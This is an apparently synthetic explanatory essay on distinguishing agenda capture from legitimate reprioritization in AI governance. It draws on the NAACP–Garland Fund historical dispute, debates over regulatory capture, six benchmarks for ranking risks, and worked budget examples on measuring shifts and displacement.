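# Telling agenda capture apart from legitimate reprioritization in AI governance

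## What agenda capture and legitimate reprioritization mean

AI governance is the work of steering how people build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, technical standards, government institutes, international meetings, and the grants that fund much of the research behind them. No governance body has the staff or money to address every risk at once, so each one ranks its concerns, whether or not it writes the ranking down. When a ranking changes, people who preferred the old one often say that somebody powerful changed it for their own benefit.

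The international AI summits are an example. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and centered the program on the gravest dangers of the most advanced systems. France named its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India named its meeting a year later the AI Impact Summit. Investment, adoption and access to the technology replaced much of the program's focus on safety. One account is that governments eager for investment and companies tired of hearing about danger took over a forum that others had set up for a different purpose. Another is that a few rich countries had written a narrow agenda and later hosts corrected it. Both accounts fit the change of titles, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

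*Agenda capture* is a shift in a body's or coalition's priorities that a stronger party brings about for its own ends and that isn't justified by the standard the body ought to follow. Someone who alleges it has to show every part of that definition, but people tend to skip the last part, that the new ranking is wrong by that standard. Letters and minutes can show who pushed for the change and why, but they can't establish that the old ranking was right. The stronger party's ends don't have to be financial. A foundation with a theory of how to change society has ends of its own, and so does a ministry with a growth target.

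*Legitimate reprioritization* is a shift in priorities justified by new evidence, a proper mandate, or a fair decision about values. A body has reason to spend less on a danger if it learns that the danger is smaller than it believed. A newly elected government may lawfully give an agency a different job without any new evidence. The members of a coalition may also decide that they care more about one harm than another, provided each has a real say in the decision.

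Some shifts in priorities are neither agenda capture nor legitimate reprioritization. A body can misread the evidence, follow a fashion or lose half its budget, and end up with priorities that nobody imposed but nobody can justify. Refuting the charge of capture therefore doesn't justify a shift, and critics who show that a shift was bad still need evidence that someone imposed it.

*Catastrophic risk* is the risk of very large, possibly irreversible harm from AI, such as mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. *Broader harms* are those already occurring or more widely spread, such as discrimination, fraud, job loss and exclusion from the technology's benefits. These labels don't rank the topics by importance. *Displacement* occurs when one risk loses attention, money or staff because another gains them. If a summit adds a day on employment but keeps all its sessions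 on weapons, weapons get a smaller share of the time without being displaced.

### Movement capture: the NAACP and the Garland Fund

The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns private funding of civil rights organizations, not AI. Economists had long used "regulatory capture" to describe an industry bending regulation in its favor. In 2019 the political scientist Megan Ming Francis extended the idea to philanthropy in *The Price of Civil Rights*, defining *movement capture* as the process by which private funders use their financial leverage to influence the decisions of civil rights organizations. She argues that an organization is most exposed when it is young or short of money and has few other donors.

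Francis's case is the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the leading American civil rights organization of the early twentieth century. For its first two decades, the NAACP's top priority was fighting lynching and mob violence. It pressed for an anti-lynching bill, which passed the House of Representatives but failed in the Senate. It also won *Moore v. Dempsey* (1923), in which the Supreme Court held that a trial dominated by a mob is not fair. Francis read the minutes of the NAACP's board from 1911 to 1940 and coded them for racial violence, education, labor and voting. Racial violence received the most attention in every year up to 1931. After that, attention to education rose sharply, and the school lawsuits that followed led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated public schools.

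The funder was the American Fund for Public Service, a radical left foundation known as the Garland Fund after Charles Garland, a young man who had not wanted his inheritance of about a million dollars. Garland told its directors not to use the money to control the policy of the groups they supported, and their first grants to the NAACP, in 1922 and 1923, paid for publicity against lynching. But the directors cared most about labor and education. An internal memo of December 1924 ranked enterprises within the labor movement first, research and educational work second, and the protection of minorities third. In May 1929, with the Fund's assets dwindling, the board stopped accepting applications and resolved to pay only for projects that its own members or committees sponsored. Francis treats this as the turning point because the directors had gone from answering requests to designing programs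 for other people to carry out.

She then traces how the priority changed. In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader and the only Black director of the Fund, had recommended five uses for its money, listing the campaign against lynching first and school funding last. In October 1929 a committee of Johnson, the Fund's treasurer Morris Ernst and the journalist Lewis Gannett proposed a campaign of roughly $300,000 for equal rights in schools, voting booths, railroads and juries. The smallest line in its budget was $10,000 for work against lynching.

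The other directors wanted something cheaper and more closely tied to labor, and in early 1930 Morris Ernst pressed Walter White of the NAACP for a new draft. When asked what the NAACP was doing about Black labor, White sent a list that began with racial violence and omitted education. He was slow to supply cost estimates. Eventually he told Ernst to specify what he wanted, adding, "I will give you what you want." The directors voted six to five to approve $100,000 for a plan that covered lawsuits over schools, segregated rail cars, juries and housing but no longer included the campaign against racial violence.

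The narrowing from four subjects to one came later, because money ran short. The Depression wiped out much of the Fund's wealth, the directors released only $10,000, and in 1934 the NAACP's new counsel, Charles Hamilton Houston, decided that this was too little to fund two national campaigns. Francis herself calls this last narrowing inevitable. She also writes that the NAACP kept fighting racial violence, but on a much smaller scale, working only in Congress and no longer in the courts and the White House.

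### The same record as strategy

The legal historian John Fabian Witt (2022), in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*, examined much of the same material and found that people had reasons for changing their minds. The Fund had spent most of the 1920s on strikes, labor papers and workers' colleges, and much of it had failed. Several directors had concluded that racial division was crippling the unions. W. E. B. Du Bois, the most radical of the NAACP's leaders, had applied to the Fund for money to study unequal schools, and Johnson had argued that better schools would help Black workers take their place in industry. A court victory could also redirect state school budgets far larger than anything a small foundation could give. On this reading, funding education was a deliberate attempt to build economic power after other attempts had failed. Witt goes further in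 a published exchange with Francis, arguing, according to Dan Ernst's (2020) *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund*, that the NAACP's leaders quietly turned the Fund's money toward an agenda they already had.

Much of the disagreement is about how far to trust what a grantee writes to a funder. The NAACP's early arguments for schools appear in letters and reports addressed to the Fund, whose directors were known to favor labor and education. Witt reads these arguments as sincere. Francis reads Johnson's 1924 recommendation on schools as an afterthought that appealed to the directors' preferences. Private correspondence between Johnson and White should be better evidence, and it does show irritation. Johnson warned White that Morris Ernst might have something in mind that he had not yet explained, and urged White to put the NAACP's own plans forward. But in the 1930 letters that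 Francis quotes, neither man objects to education by name. She infers the objection from White's delay and from what he left off his list, which is reasonable but contestable. Her case is weaker because, according to her own footnote, the decision to open with school funding appears in a synopsis that Johnson wrote in June 1930.

The money is ambiguous evidence too. Witt calculates that the litigation campaign received barely $30,000, about 3 percent of what the Garland Fund spent in its lifetime, and that NAACP lawyers continued the work for a quarter of a century. An organization that was only following the money might be expected to return to its old priority when the money ran out. But $30,000 was a large sum for the NAACP, which according to Francis had never had a foundation grant or a gift of $1,000 or more before the Fund's. An organization may also keep litigating because it has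 already hired lawyers and begun a line of cases.

Francis anticipates the strategic reading and grants it some merit. She objects that it can make any shift look voluntary in hindsight, since an organization that needs money always has a reason to please its donor, and that it relies on the funder's account of what the NAACP's Black leaders wanted. This is a fair warning about method, and it also applies to claims of capture. Someone who expects capture can read a slow reply as resistance and a cooperative one as submission, and then nothing in the archive could count against the charge.

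### Benefit, sincerity and error

Even if the Garland Fund's directors got exactly what they wanted, that alone would not make the shift capture. Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)*, discusses the legal scholar Derrick Bell's thesis of "interest convergence", the claim that Black Americans gained rights when those gains happened to suit white Americans. Witt answers that Du Bois, Johnson and White sought such convergence on purpose. The population was nearly 90 percent white, and neither major party offered Black citizens any real influence, so a program that served nobody else's interests had little chance. If a benefit to the stronger side proved capture, every successful alliance between unequal partners would count as capture. Likewise, an AI rule that requires expensive safety tests may be the right rule even if it pleases a large company that can afford them.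 Still, the benefit gives the stronger side a motive, which is a reason to check whether the weaker side had good grounds of its own for the change.

A sincere change of priorities can also be a mistake. Even if Witt is right and the NAACP's leaders chose schools freely and for good reasons, they could still have chosen wrongly. Witt himself cites estimates that desegregation displaced nearly 40,000 Black teachers and 2,250 Black principals in the 25 years after *Brown*, and he describes how residential segregation undermined much of the plan's economic rationale. Historians still argue over whether the choice was right. Problems that appeared decades later don't show that it was unreasonable in 1930, but they do show why the leaders' sincerity can't settle whether it was mistaken.

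Movement capture, as Francis defines it, concerns who set the agenda, while agenda capture also requires a judgment that the shift was unjustified. Francis says explicitly that she is not asking whether a campaign against racial violence would have succeeded. A reader could therefore accept all her archival findings and still deny that agenda capture took place, because they think schools were the better priority. Another reader could reply that the standard for judging the shift includes a Black organization's right to choose its own priorities, which would make the directors' pressure wrong in itself, however good their idea. More archival evidence would not resolve this disagreement, because the two readers disagree about the standard.

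### Four accusations in AI governance

Critics accuse several different groups of capturing the AI governance agenda. Some say that AI companies use the fear of catastrophe to shape rules in their own favor, for instance rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Others say that wealthy philanthropists put catastrophic risk on the agenda by paying the researchers, advisers and advocates who talk about it. This charge is the closest to Francis's. A third group says that industry and the ministries responsible for economic growth pushed catastrophic risk aside once it became inconvenient. And some say that security agencies narrowed "safety" to the matters they already handle, such as weapons and cyberattacks, leaving out other dangers.

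The accusers disagree about which way the agenda has been bent, and more than one of them could be right, about different bodies or about the same body at different times. Each charge needs the same examination, in this order:

1. Choose the standard by which to judge the body's priorities, before looking at who gained.
2. Measure whether the priorities moved, and whether a gain for one risk caused a loss for another.
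3. Compare the shift with changes in the evidence about risk over the same period.
4. Look for signs of capture: facts that would be likelier if a stronger party had steered the change than if it had not.
5. Rule out principled disagreement, meaning a difference over values or facts that people sincerely hold, whoever benefits.
6. Weigh the evidence together, and say how confident the conclusion can be.

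## Choosing a standard for what the priorities should be

Suppose a government institute has $100 million a year to spend on AI risk, with $70 million going to preventing a rare catastrophe and $30 million to reducing a harm that kills people every year. A new director reverses the split, and emails later show that a large AI company asked for the change. Even so, the company may have persuaded the institute to correct a mistake.

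An accuser who calls this capture needs a *benchmark*, a stated standard of right priorities against which to judge the shift. Without one, "the company captured the institute" and "the company persuaded the institute" describe the same facts. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, finds no such benchmark in a chapter by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee on the US Department of Transportation. Yackee inferred capture where business participated disproportionately in rulemaking over a long period and consistently influenced the results, at least when that influence went against other political actors. But she never specified which rules would have served the public, and her data would look the same if business had simply persuaded the department.

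Wallach thinks accusers gain from leaving the benchmark out, because a charge of capture lets them dismiss a policy's defenders as tools of special interests without showing that the policy is bad. The omission can also be innocent, since people who share a ranking often don't notice that they are using one. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied that such dismissals overlook what risk management implies for dividing time and resources. Anyone who complains that catastrophe "distracts" from present harms, or that broader harms "dilute" a safety agenda, has already ranked one concern above the other.

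### The dispute over "the" public interest

Wallach was reviewing *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a collection whose editors, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, define regulatory capture partly as turning regulation away from the public interest. Anyone who alleges capture under this definition has to say what the public interest is. Wallach objects that "the" public interest is very hard to identify, and he points out that the editors concede this in a footnote, where they admit that probably no case meets their definition without controversy. Even for their nearest candidate, the Civil Aeronautics Board of the early 1970s, the evidence of capture is weaker than the board's reputation suggests.

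Many of the disputes are about how to balance conflicting values. American mine safety is one of Wallach's examples. Critics say the mining industry dominates its regulator, while Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer argue that the agency follows elections, easing off under pro-business administrations and tightening up after accidents that shock the public. Voters who chose a pro-business government may have wanted a lenient regulator. Wallach would rather people criticized policies on their merits, and he sympathizes with Judge Richard Posner's suggestion, in the same book, that it might be clearer to retire the term "regulatory capture".

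Wallach is right that nobody can define the public interest in a way everyone accepts, but an accuser doesn't need such a definition. She can say that the institute has departed from its founding law, or from the split that would save the most lives, and readers can see which standard she is using and reject it if they disagree. Her verdict then depends on the standard she chose, which is a real drawback. Dropping the idea of capture also has a drawback, because arguing about the merits can establish whether 30/70 is a good split, but not whether somebody imposed it.

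Six benchmarks cover most arguments about priorities in AI governance. Two, expected harm and priority for people already harmed, are rules for ranking risks. Under the other four, the ranking should come from the legislature, the public, scientists, or the participants in a fair process.

### The legal mandate

Carpenter's answer, in an article for ProMarket, is to read the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and, if challenged, the courts have upheld. Capture then means that special interests have bent policy toward industry and away from the statute's purpose. This standard is public, elected officials chose it, and it predates the dispute. Courts already compare agencies' decisions with legislation. The standard also separates capture from ordinary bad policy, because Carpenter notes that inefficient regulations do not in themselves amount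 to capture.

A legislature can mandate the wrong thing. The Minerals Management Service oversaw offshore drilling in the United States before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of April 2010. Christopher Carrigan, whose study Wallach summarizes, found a broad public consensus behind the agency's preference for energy production. The agency looked like a clear case of capture because some of its officials had taken bribes and lavish gifts from companies they regulated, but it was carrying out its mandate when it hurried to open 5.8 million acres of the Gulf of Mexico to development. Judged by that mandate, its priorities were in order, even though the policy ended badly.

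A defender of the benchmark can reply that it correctly directs the complaint at the law rather than at the officials. If a law requires an agency to put production first, more upright officials will still do so, and the remedy is to change the law.

That reply works only where the law is reasonably clear. In the 1990s the Food and Drug Administration tried to regulate tobacco under its existing statute. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another contributor to the book, treats the attempt as obviously right and attributes the opposition to capture by the tobacco industry. Wallach answers that the statute would seemingly have forced tobacco off the market, since nobody could have shown it to be safe, and that every former chief counsel of the agency opposed this use of the law. *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured*, The Regulatory Review's report of a panel discussion, describes a related worry from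 the law professor Neomi Rao. She argues that Congress often delegates authority to agencies to get around its own gridlock, which bypasses the constitutional process meant to protect the public.

In AI governance, the mandate is often an even weaker standard. A summit has no statute, and a private foundation answers mainly to its charter and its donors. If a minister can rewrite an institute's remit with an announcement, nearly any shift the minister wants will conform to the remit.

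### Expected harm reduced per unit of effort

The expected harm of a risk is its probability multiplied by the size of the harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) notes that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organizations to rank risks this way and allocate effort in proportion. Ranking risks by expected harm is morally appealing because it gives each death the same weight, whether it happens in a rare disaster or is one of a steady number that nobody reports.

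Give the invented institute some numbers. The catastrophe would kill 10 million people, and the continuing harm is equal to 2,000 deaths a year. If *p* is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year, its expected harm is larger only when

10,000,000 × *p* > 2,000, that is, *p* > 0.0002, or 0.02% a year.

The catastrophe and the continuing harm cause the same number of expected deaths, 2,000 a year, if the catastrophe's yearly probability is one in 5,000, or 0.02%. At 0.1%, the catastrophe causes 10,000 expected deaths a year, and a budget proportional to expected deaths would be split about 83/17 between the catastrophe and the continuing harm. At 0.005%, it causes 500, and the split would be 20/80. The institute's old split of 70/30 is closer to the 83/17 budget, and its new split of 30/70 is closer to the 20/80 one. Since no such catastrophe has happened, its probability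 can't be calculated from past cases, and two careful people could easily hold these two estimates.

Ranking by expected harm also leaves out how much harm the money can prevent. Suppose that an extra $1 million would reduce the catastrophe's probability by a hundredth of its value, or the continuing harm by a tenth. If the catastrophe has a yearly probability of 0.1%, the institute would prevent 100 expected deaths a year by spending the money on the catastrophe and 200 by spending it on the continuing harm. The next million should now go to the catastrophe only if its probability exceeds 0.2%, ten times the earlier threshold. Someone could therefore consistently believe that the catastrophe is much the larger danger and support moving money away from it.

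The obvious weakness is the quality of the inputs. Saeri and colleagues report that experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5% if organizations and governments add no new safeguards. They also cite forecasting tournaments that gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The experts' threshold was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while one tournament used 800 million deaths. A body that cites a probability without its definition can use it to justify a very large or very small budget.

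Very large harms make this worse. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive, its expected harm would be greater at any yearly probability above one in four million, and no one can tell one in four million from one in forty million with the evidence now available.

Despite these objections, the calculation can still test whether a position is consistent. Someone who defends the 30/70 split on grounds of expected harm, and who thinks money works equally well on both risks, has to believe that the catastrophe's yearly probability is below 0.02%, and others can ask them to justify that belief.

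### What the public wants

The public pays for government institutes and bears the risks they study, so there is a strong case for letting its wishes set the priorities. American pollsters asked about those wishes repeatedly in the autumn of 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September survey of 2,140 adults, in which 64% thought development was too fast and 8% too slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it about competing with China.

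Human control falls under catastrophic risk and jobs fall under broader harms, so respondents put one concern from each level at the top. They could call every concern important, though, so their answers don't show how they would divide a limited budget.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included a forced choice: 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. But a person could use AI to make a weapon of mass destruction, so the choice doesn't separate catastrophic risk from broader harms. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that voters chose protecting "public interests" over promoting innovation by 80% to 19%. That margin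 is decisive, but it leaves open what those interests are.

An earlier study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), separated the two kinds of risk more cleanly. Its three survey experiments, conducted in 2024, included 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. In the last and largest, American respondents rated immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job loss as more likely than existential ones, but judged that both would have about equal impact if they occurred. Reading headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe but didn't consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. A reader going by likelihood might conclude that the public favored 30/70 in 2024. Concern about survival looks high in the 2026 polls, but the questions and samples differ, so the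 figures don't establish that opinion moved.

Public attention can also change faster than any institute can hire staff. In autumn 2026 the pollster David Shor, quoted on the AI safety blog thezvi, said that the importance voters attached to AI had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. It still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. It is also unclear which public to ask. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes pessimism about jobs and inequality across 37 countries, and an international body has no obvious reason to give Americans the deciding vote.

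Polling can still rule some shifts out. In the Quinnipiac survey, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that two-thirds of people in Britain told King's College London researchers that AI companies should be closely regulated, even if development slowed as a result. So the public's answers may not settle whether the split should be 70/30 or 30/70, but they count heavily against moving the money from either risk to speeding up the industry.

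### Scientific judgment

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans most trust independent experts outside government and the industry to regulate AI. That suggests another benchmark, which is that a body should rank risks as the people who study them do. Specialists can judge whether a danger is technically plausible, and a panel of them is less easily panicked than an electorate.

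The best recent evidence on what experts would choose is a study by Saeri and colleagues. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three anonymous rounds, in which they could see each other's ratings and reasons and revise their own. They rated dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralization of power, and false information as the most severe. The average severity of these five risks ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, so the order among them means little. Each expert also picked three top concerns, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among top concerns but twentieth by severity.

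The study also blurs the distinction between catastrophic risk and broader harms, because it counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. By that definition, the experts gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years even with practical safeguards in place, compared with 12% for weapons and cyberattacks. A body that moved money from weapons to unemployment would therefore still be addressing a possible catastrophe.

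Experts can judge some parts of a ranking better than others. A specialist in AI may know how likely a cyberattack is, but has no special authority on how many lost jobs are as bad as one death. Saeri and colleagues had to set such equivalences in their severity scale, and they acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million in their definition. Experts also have interests of their own. In the ProMarket article, Carpenter warns against treating universities as neutral judges of capture, since they increasingly depend on government and corporate support.

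These are reasons to use scientific judgment to rule out some rankings, and to choose among the rest on other grounds. An institute that dropped its work on weapons on the grounds that the danger was negligible would contradict most of the available expert opinion, but one that kept some of that work and moved the rest of the money to work on unemployment would not.

### Priority for people already harmed or excluded

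Counting every death equally ignores who dies. Many people think a harm is worse when it falls on those who are already badly off, and the philosophical view called *prioritarianism* gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. Another argument is that people whom a technology has already injured have a claim to repair from those who built or allowed it, which the possible victims of a future disaster do not yet have.

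*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* applies this thinking to the global South. It accepts that existential risk deserves some attention but questions calling it the most important risk, and it repeats one author's earlier charge that wealthy parties are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering." It cites Kenya, among other examples, which had misinformation wars even before large language models. The paper also finds it inadequate to focus on immediate harms as rich countries describe them, such as the House of Lords' list of cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation. An institute in London could therefore move its whole budget to present harms and still neglect the people this benchmark is meant to protect. Countries without access to AI also miss its benefits, which is part of the case for the later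 summits' interest in development.

The main objection is that a catastrophe would also kill poor people, and probably more of them than rich people, since the poor have fewer means of protecting themselves. So concern for the worst off doesn't automatically favor present harms over future ones.

How far it favors them depends on the weight, which advocates rarely state. If the catastrophe's yearly probability is 0.1%, its expected toll is five times that of the continuing harm, so the continuing harm comes first only if each of its deaths counts more than five times as much as a death in the catastrophe, a weight few people would defend. If the probability is 0.03%, the expected tolls are 3,000 deaths from the catastrophe and 2,000 from the continuing harm, and a weight just above one and a half is enough. This benchmark is most persuasive when the expected harms are fairly close, or when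 the case rests mainly on the argument from repair.

### A fair procedure

At the panel described in The Regulatory Review, Rao said it was hard even to imagine an uncaptured regulator, because the public interest is so hard to pin down. She concluded that what matters is a fair process for making law. Philosophers call this idea *pure procedural justice*. It holds that where there is no independent test of the right outcome, a fair process makes its outcome right, as a fair lottery does. Applied to AI governance, this standard requires that everyone affected by a ranking of priorities have a voice in it. The complaint that the Garland Fund's pressure wronged the NAACP, whatever the merits of the school lawsuits, rests on this standard.

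There is some evidence that the people affected by AI lack a voice. Experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues rated AI users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but as minimally or moderately responsible for dealing with them. One expert explained that affected people lack the power to reduce the risks. Developers and governments have that power, and developers bear much less of the harm.

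A fair process can still produce a terrible ranking. It also can't include everyone, because people not yet born can't take part and foreigners seldom have a vote. Even an open process may be unequal in practice. Mark Calabria of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the same panel that complexity is "the friend of industry", since industry can influence rules that the public can't follow. Carpenter suggested that one practical sign of an uncaptured regulator is that industry has no advantage when the agency publishes a draft rule and invites comments.

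Defenders of procedure can grant all this and still say that people who lose an argument about values have more reason to accept the decision if they took part in making it. That seems right for disagreements about how to weigh jobs against disasters, but the argument is much weaker when the losing side is correct about a probability.

### One budget, six verdicts

The table applies all six benchmarks to the invented institute. For each benchmark, it adds one hypothetical fact for judging whether the move from 70/30 to 30/70 was a correction or a departure.

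| Benchmark | Supposed fact | Verdict on the move to 30/70 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | The founding law lists mass-casualty risks as the first duty | Departure |
| Expected harm per unit of effort | The catastrophe's yearly probability is 0.1%, and money works equally well on both risks | Departure (at 0.005%, a correction) |
| What the public wants | In a survey that forces a choice, most people prefer work on the continuing harm | Correction |
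| Scientific judgment | Most specialists think the catastrophe needs the larger share | Departure |
| People already harmed or excluded | The continuing harm falls mainly on poor communities, and the case for repair is strong | Correction |
| Fair procedure | The director consulted the company and nobody else | Departure, whichever way the money moved |

All these facts can be true at once. Someone who distrusts the company will tend to judge by the founding law, while someone who likes the new split will tend to judge by the survey, and both can be sincere. The working rule is therefore to choose the benchmark before looking at who gained, and then to test whether the conclusion holds under a different one.

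Fixing the standard in advance means writing it down, along with the reason it suits the body in question. The mandate is the natural place to start for an agency with a clear statute, but for a coalition with no statute, the members' agreed aims and their say in changing them are more relevant. To check the choice, an accuser can imagine that the money had moved the other way at the request of a safety charity. If they would then want a different standard, they chose the first one for its result.

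The verdict of capture should be tested by whether it flips under a benchmark that an informed opponent could reasonably hold. Here it does, so the accuser should make the narrower claim that the institute departed from its founding law. The table's tally of four departures to two corrections doesn't establish capture, because the benchmarks overlap (legislators answer to voters, and voters trust experts) and some fit the body better than others. If the director had spent the $40 million on advertising the company's products, the change would have failed every benchmark in the table, and the argument could move on to who caused it.

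## Measuring whether priorities moved and whether anything was displaced

The invented institute's accounts show $40 million moving from one risk to the other, so its priorities clearly changed. Real organizations rarely publish figures that clear. People who say an agenda has shifted often point to a new name, a minister's speech or the title of a meeting, all of which can change while the staff keep doing the same work. The staff can also take up different work without a change of name.

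### Evidence of a shift, from names to binding duties

The more a body has to give up to make a change, the better evidence the change is that priorities moved. Rewording a speech requires giving up almost nothing, while reassigning a team means that some other work stops. The usual kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, are names and speeches, agenda text, published outputs, staff, money, and binding duties. This order is only a rule of thumb, because each kind can mislead.

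Speakers tailor their message to the audience, and governments choose names partly for their appeal. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines 35 speeches, press releases and statements by ten African governments and the African Union, along with 13 national AI strategies. It rates Ethiopia's speeches low on attention to safety but the country's strategy medium to high. Comparing that strategy with a later speech would suggest that attention to safety had declined, when only the type of document had changed.

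Agenda text, such as a strategy, work program or summit declaration, is better evidence because officials usually negotiate it line by line. But it can list aims that nobody has funded. Iluobe and Selvan warn that national strategies often contain aspirations that a government can't soon carry out. A topic may also drop off an agenda because the work is finished or another forum has taken it over.

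Reports, safety tests and technical guidance show what a governance body actually worked on, but they appear late, so this year's reports may reflect the priorities of two years ago. Work on weapons may also stay secret, which makes the body look less concerned with catastrophe than it is.

Staff are harder to reassign for show, since a specialist in biological weapons can't easily start studying bias in hiring software. Still, a headcount can include vacant posts, and a manager can retitle a job without changing the work. Money is the easiest measure to compare across years, provided the figures show actual spending rather than announced funding. But spending reflects prices as well as priorities. Testing whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon may require expensive computing, while a study of how workers fare under automated management may need only a few salaries.

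Binding duties are the strongest evidence that priorities moved, because they outlast the people who wrote them and somebody can be penalized for ignoring them, but they are slow to enact. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found that several US measures took over a year to go from proposal to enactment, and one took 664 days. A new law can therefore reflect priorities from when it was proposed, and if nobody enforces it, it may not reflect a priority at all.

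If the name changed but the staff, money and duties did not, the finding should be that the presentation changed.

### Counting risks in policy documents

Hung and colleagues offer the most detailed count of risk topics in American policy. They took 684 federal AI documents, both proposed and enacted, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026, and checked each for 24 risks. They separated documents that merely mention a risk from those that set out clear measures against it, typically in a paragraph or more. Their counts for eight of the risks are:

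| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Competitive dynamics between developers or states | 251 | 41 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
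| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

More than twice as many documents mention competitive dynamics as mention cyberattacks and weapons, but fewer contain detailed measures on competitive dynamics. The ranking therefore depends on whether an analyst counts mentions or detailed measures. Federal documents also discuss weapons more often than discrimination, and discrimination more often than AI systems pursuing their own goals, so the table doesn't divide neatly into a favored camp and a neglected one.

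These totals combine six years, so they can't show whether priorities moved. They give a narrow bill the same weight as a major executive order. They also leave out general laws that apply to AI without naming it, which makes some broader harms look less regulated than they are.

The classification adds its own errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, classified documents from an archive kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to CSET, the researchers chose the model by comparing five models with six human reviewers on just six documents. The MIT AI Risk Repository, the project behind the classification, cautions that the model tends to count documents as covering a risk when they only use the language of governance. Its *AI Governance Map* says that the model understood "governance failure", the failure of rules and oversight to keep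 up with AI, too poorly for anyone to conclude that the category is among the most covered. Yet in the count by Hung and colleagues, governance failure has the most documents with detailed measures, 107. Their scoring rules tell the model not to count a document just because it describes governance structures, but it isn't clear that this solved the problem.

To measure a shift, researchers would have to run the count year by year on the same kinds of document and keep enacted measures separate from proposals. They would also need to check a sample from every year by hand, because vocabulary changes. If officials start writing "security" where they used to write "safety", a search for the old word will show a decline even if they still mean the same dangers.

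### A larger budget with a smaller share

The same accurate figures can support opposite conclusions. Suppose a second institute has a budget of $20 million, with 75% for catastrophic risk and the rest for broader harms. Three years later, the budget is $60 million and the share for catastrophic risk is 40%. The share has fallen, but the amount for catastrophic risk has risen from $15 million to $24 million.

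Before: 0.75 × $20 million = $15 million for catastrophic risk, leaving $5 million for broader harms.

After: 0.40 × $60 million = $24 million for catastrophic risk, leaving $36 million for broader harms.

Catastrophic risk's share of total spending fell by nearly half, even though spending on it rose by 60%. This is *dilution*, in which a topic's share shrinks because the total grows faster than spending on it. Spending on catastrophic risk would have fallen only if its new share had been below 25%.

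Whether dilution matters depends on the standard used. If the institute must be able to test every powerful new model for dangerous capabilities, what matters is whether $24 million is enough to pay for that testing. If spending should be proportional to expected harm, the drop from 75% to 40% needs a justification even though the dollar amount grew.

To test for displacement, an analyst has to compare the $24 million with what catastrophic risk would have received without the new work on broader harms. If the legislature added $40 million only because the public was worried about fraud and jobs, the budget would otherwise have stayed at $20 million, and catastrophic risk gained $9 million from the expansion. If the budget would have reached $60 million anyway under the old split, catastrophic risk would have received $45 million, so it lost $21 million. Under the old split, catastrophic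 risk's 75% share would equal $24 million at a budget of $32 million, so anyone alleging displacement on that basis has to show that the budget would have exceeded $32 million without the new work. The institute's earlier funding requests might show whether it would have.

A rising budget can also hide the displacement of resources that money can't increase, such as a board's time. Suppose the institute's board meets for 40 hours a year and divides its time in the same proportions as the institute divides its money. The board's hours on catastrophic risk fall from 30 to 16, even though the program has more researchers than before.

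### How the baseline year creates or hides a shift

If the same institute had $10 million in an earlier year and spent 30% of it on catastrophic risk, the direction of the change depends on the starting year. A critic who starts from the 75% year can correctly say the share fell to 40%, while one who starts from the earlier year can correctly say it rose from 30% to 40%.

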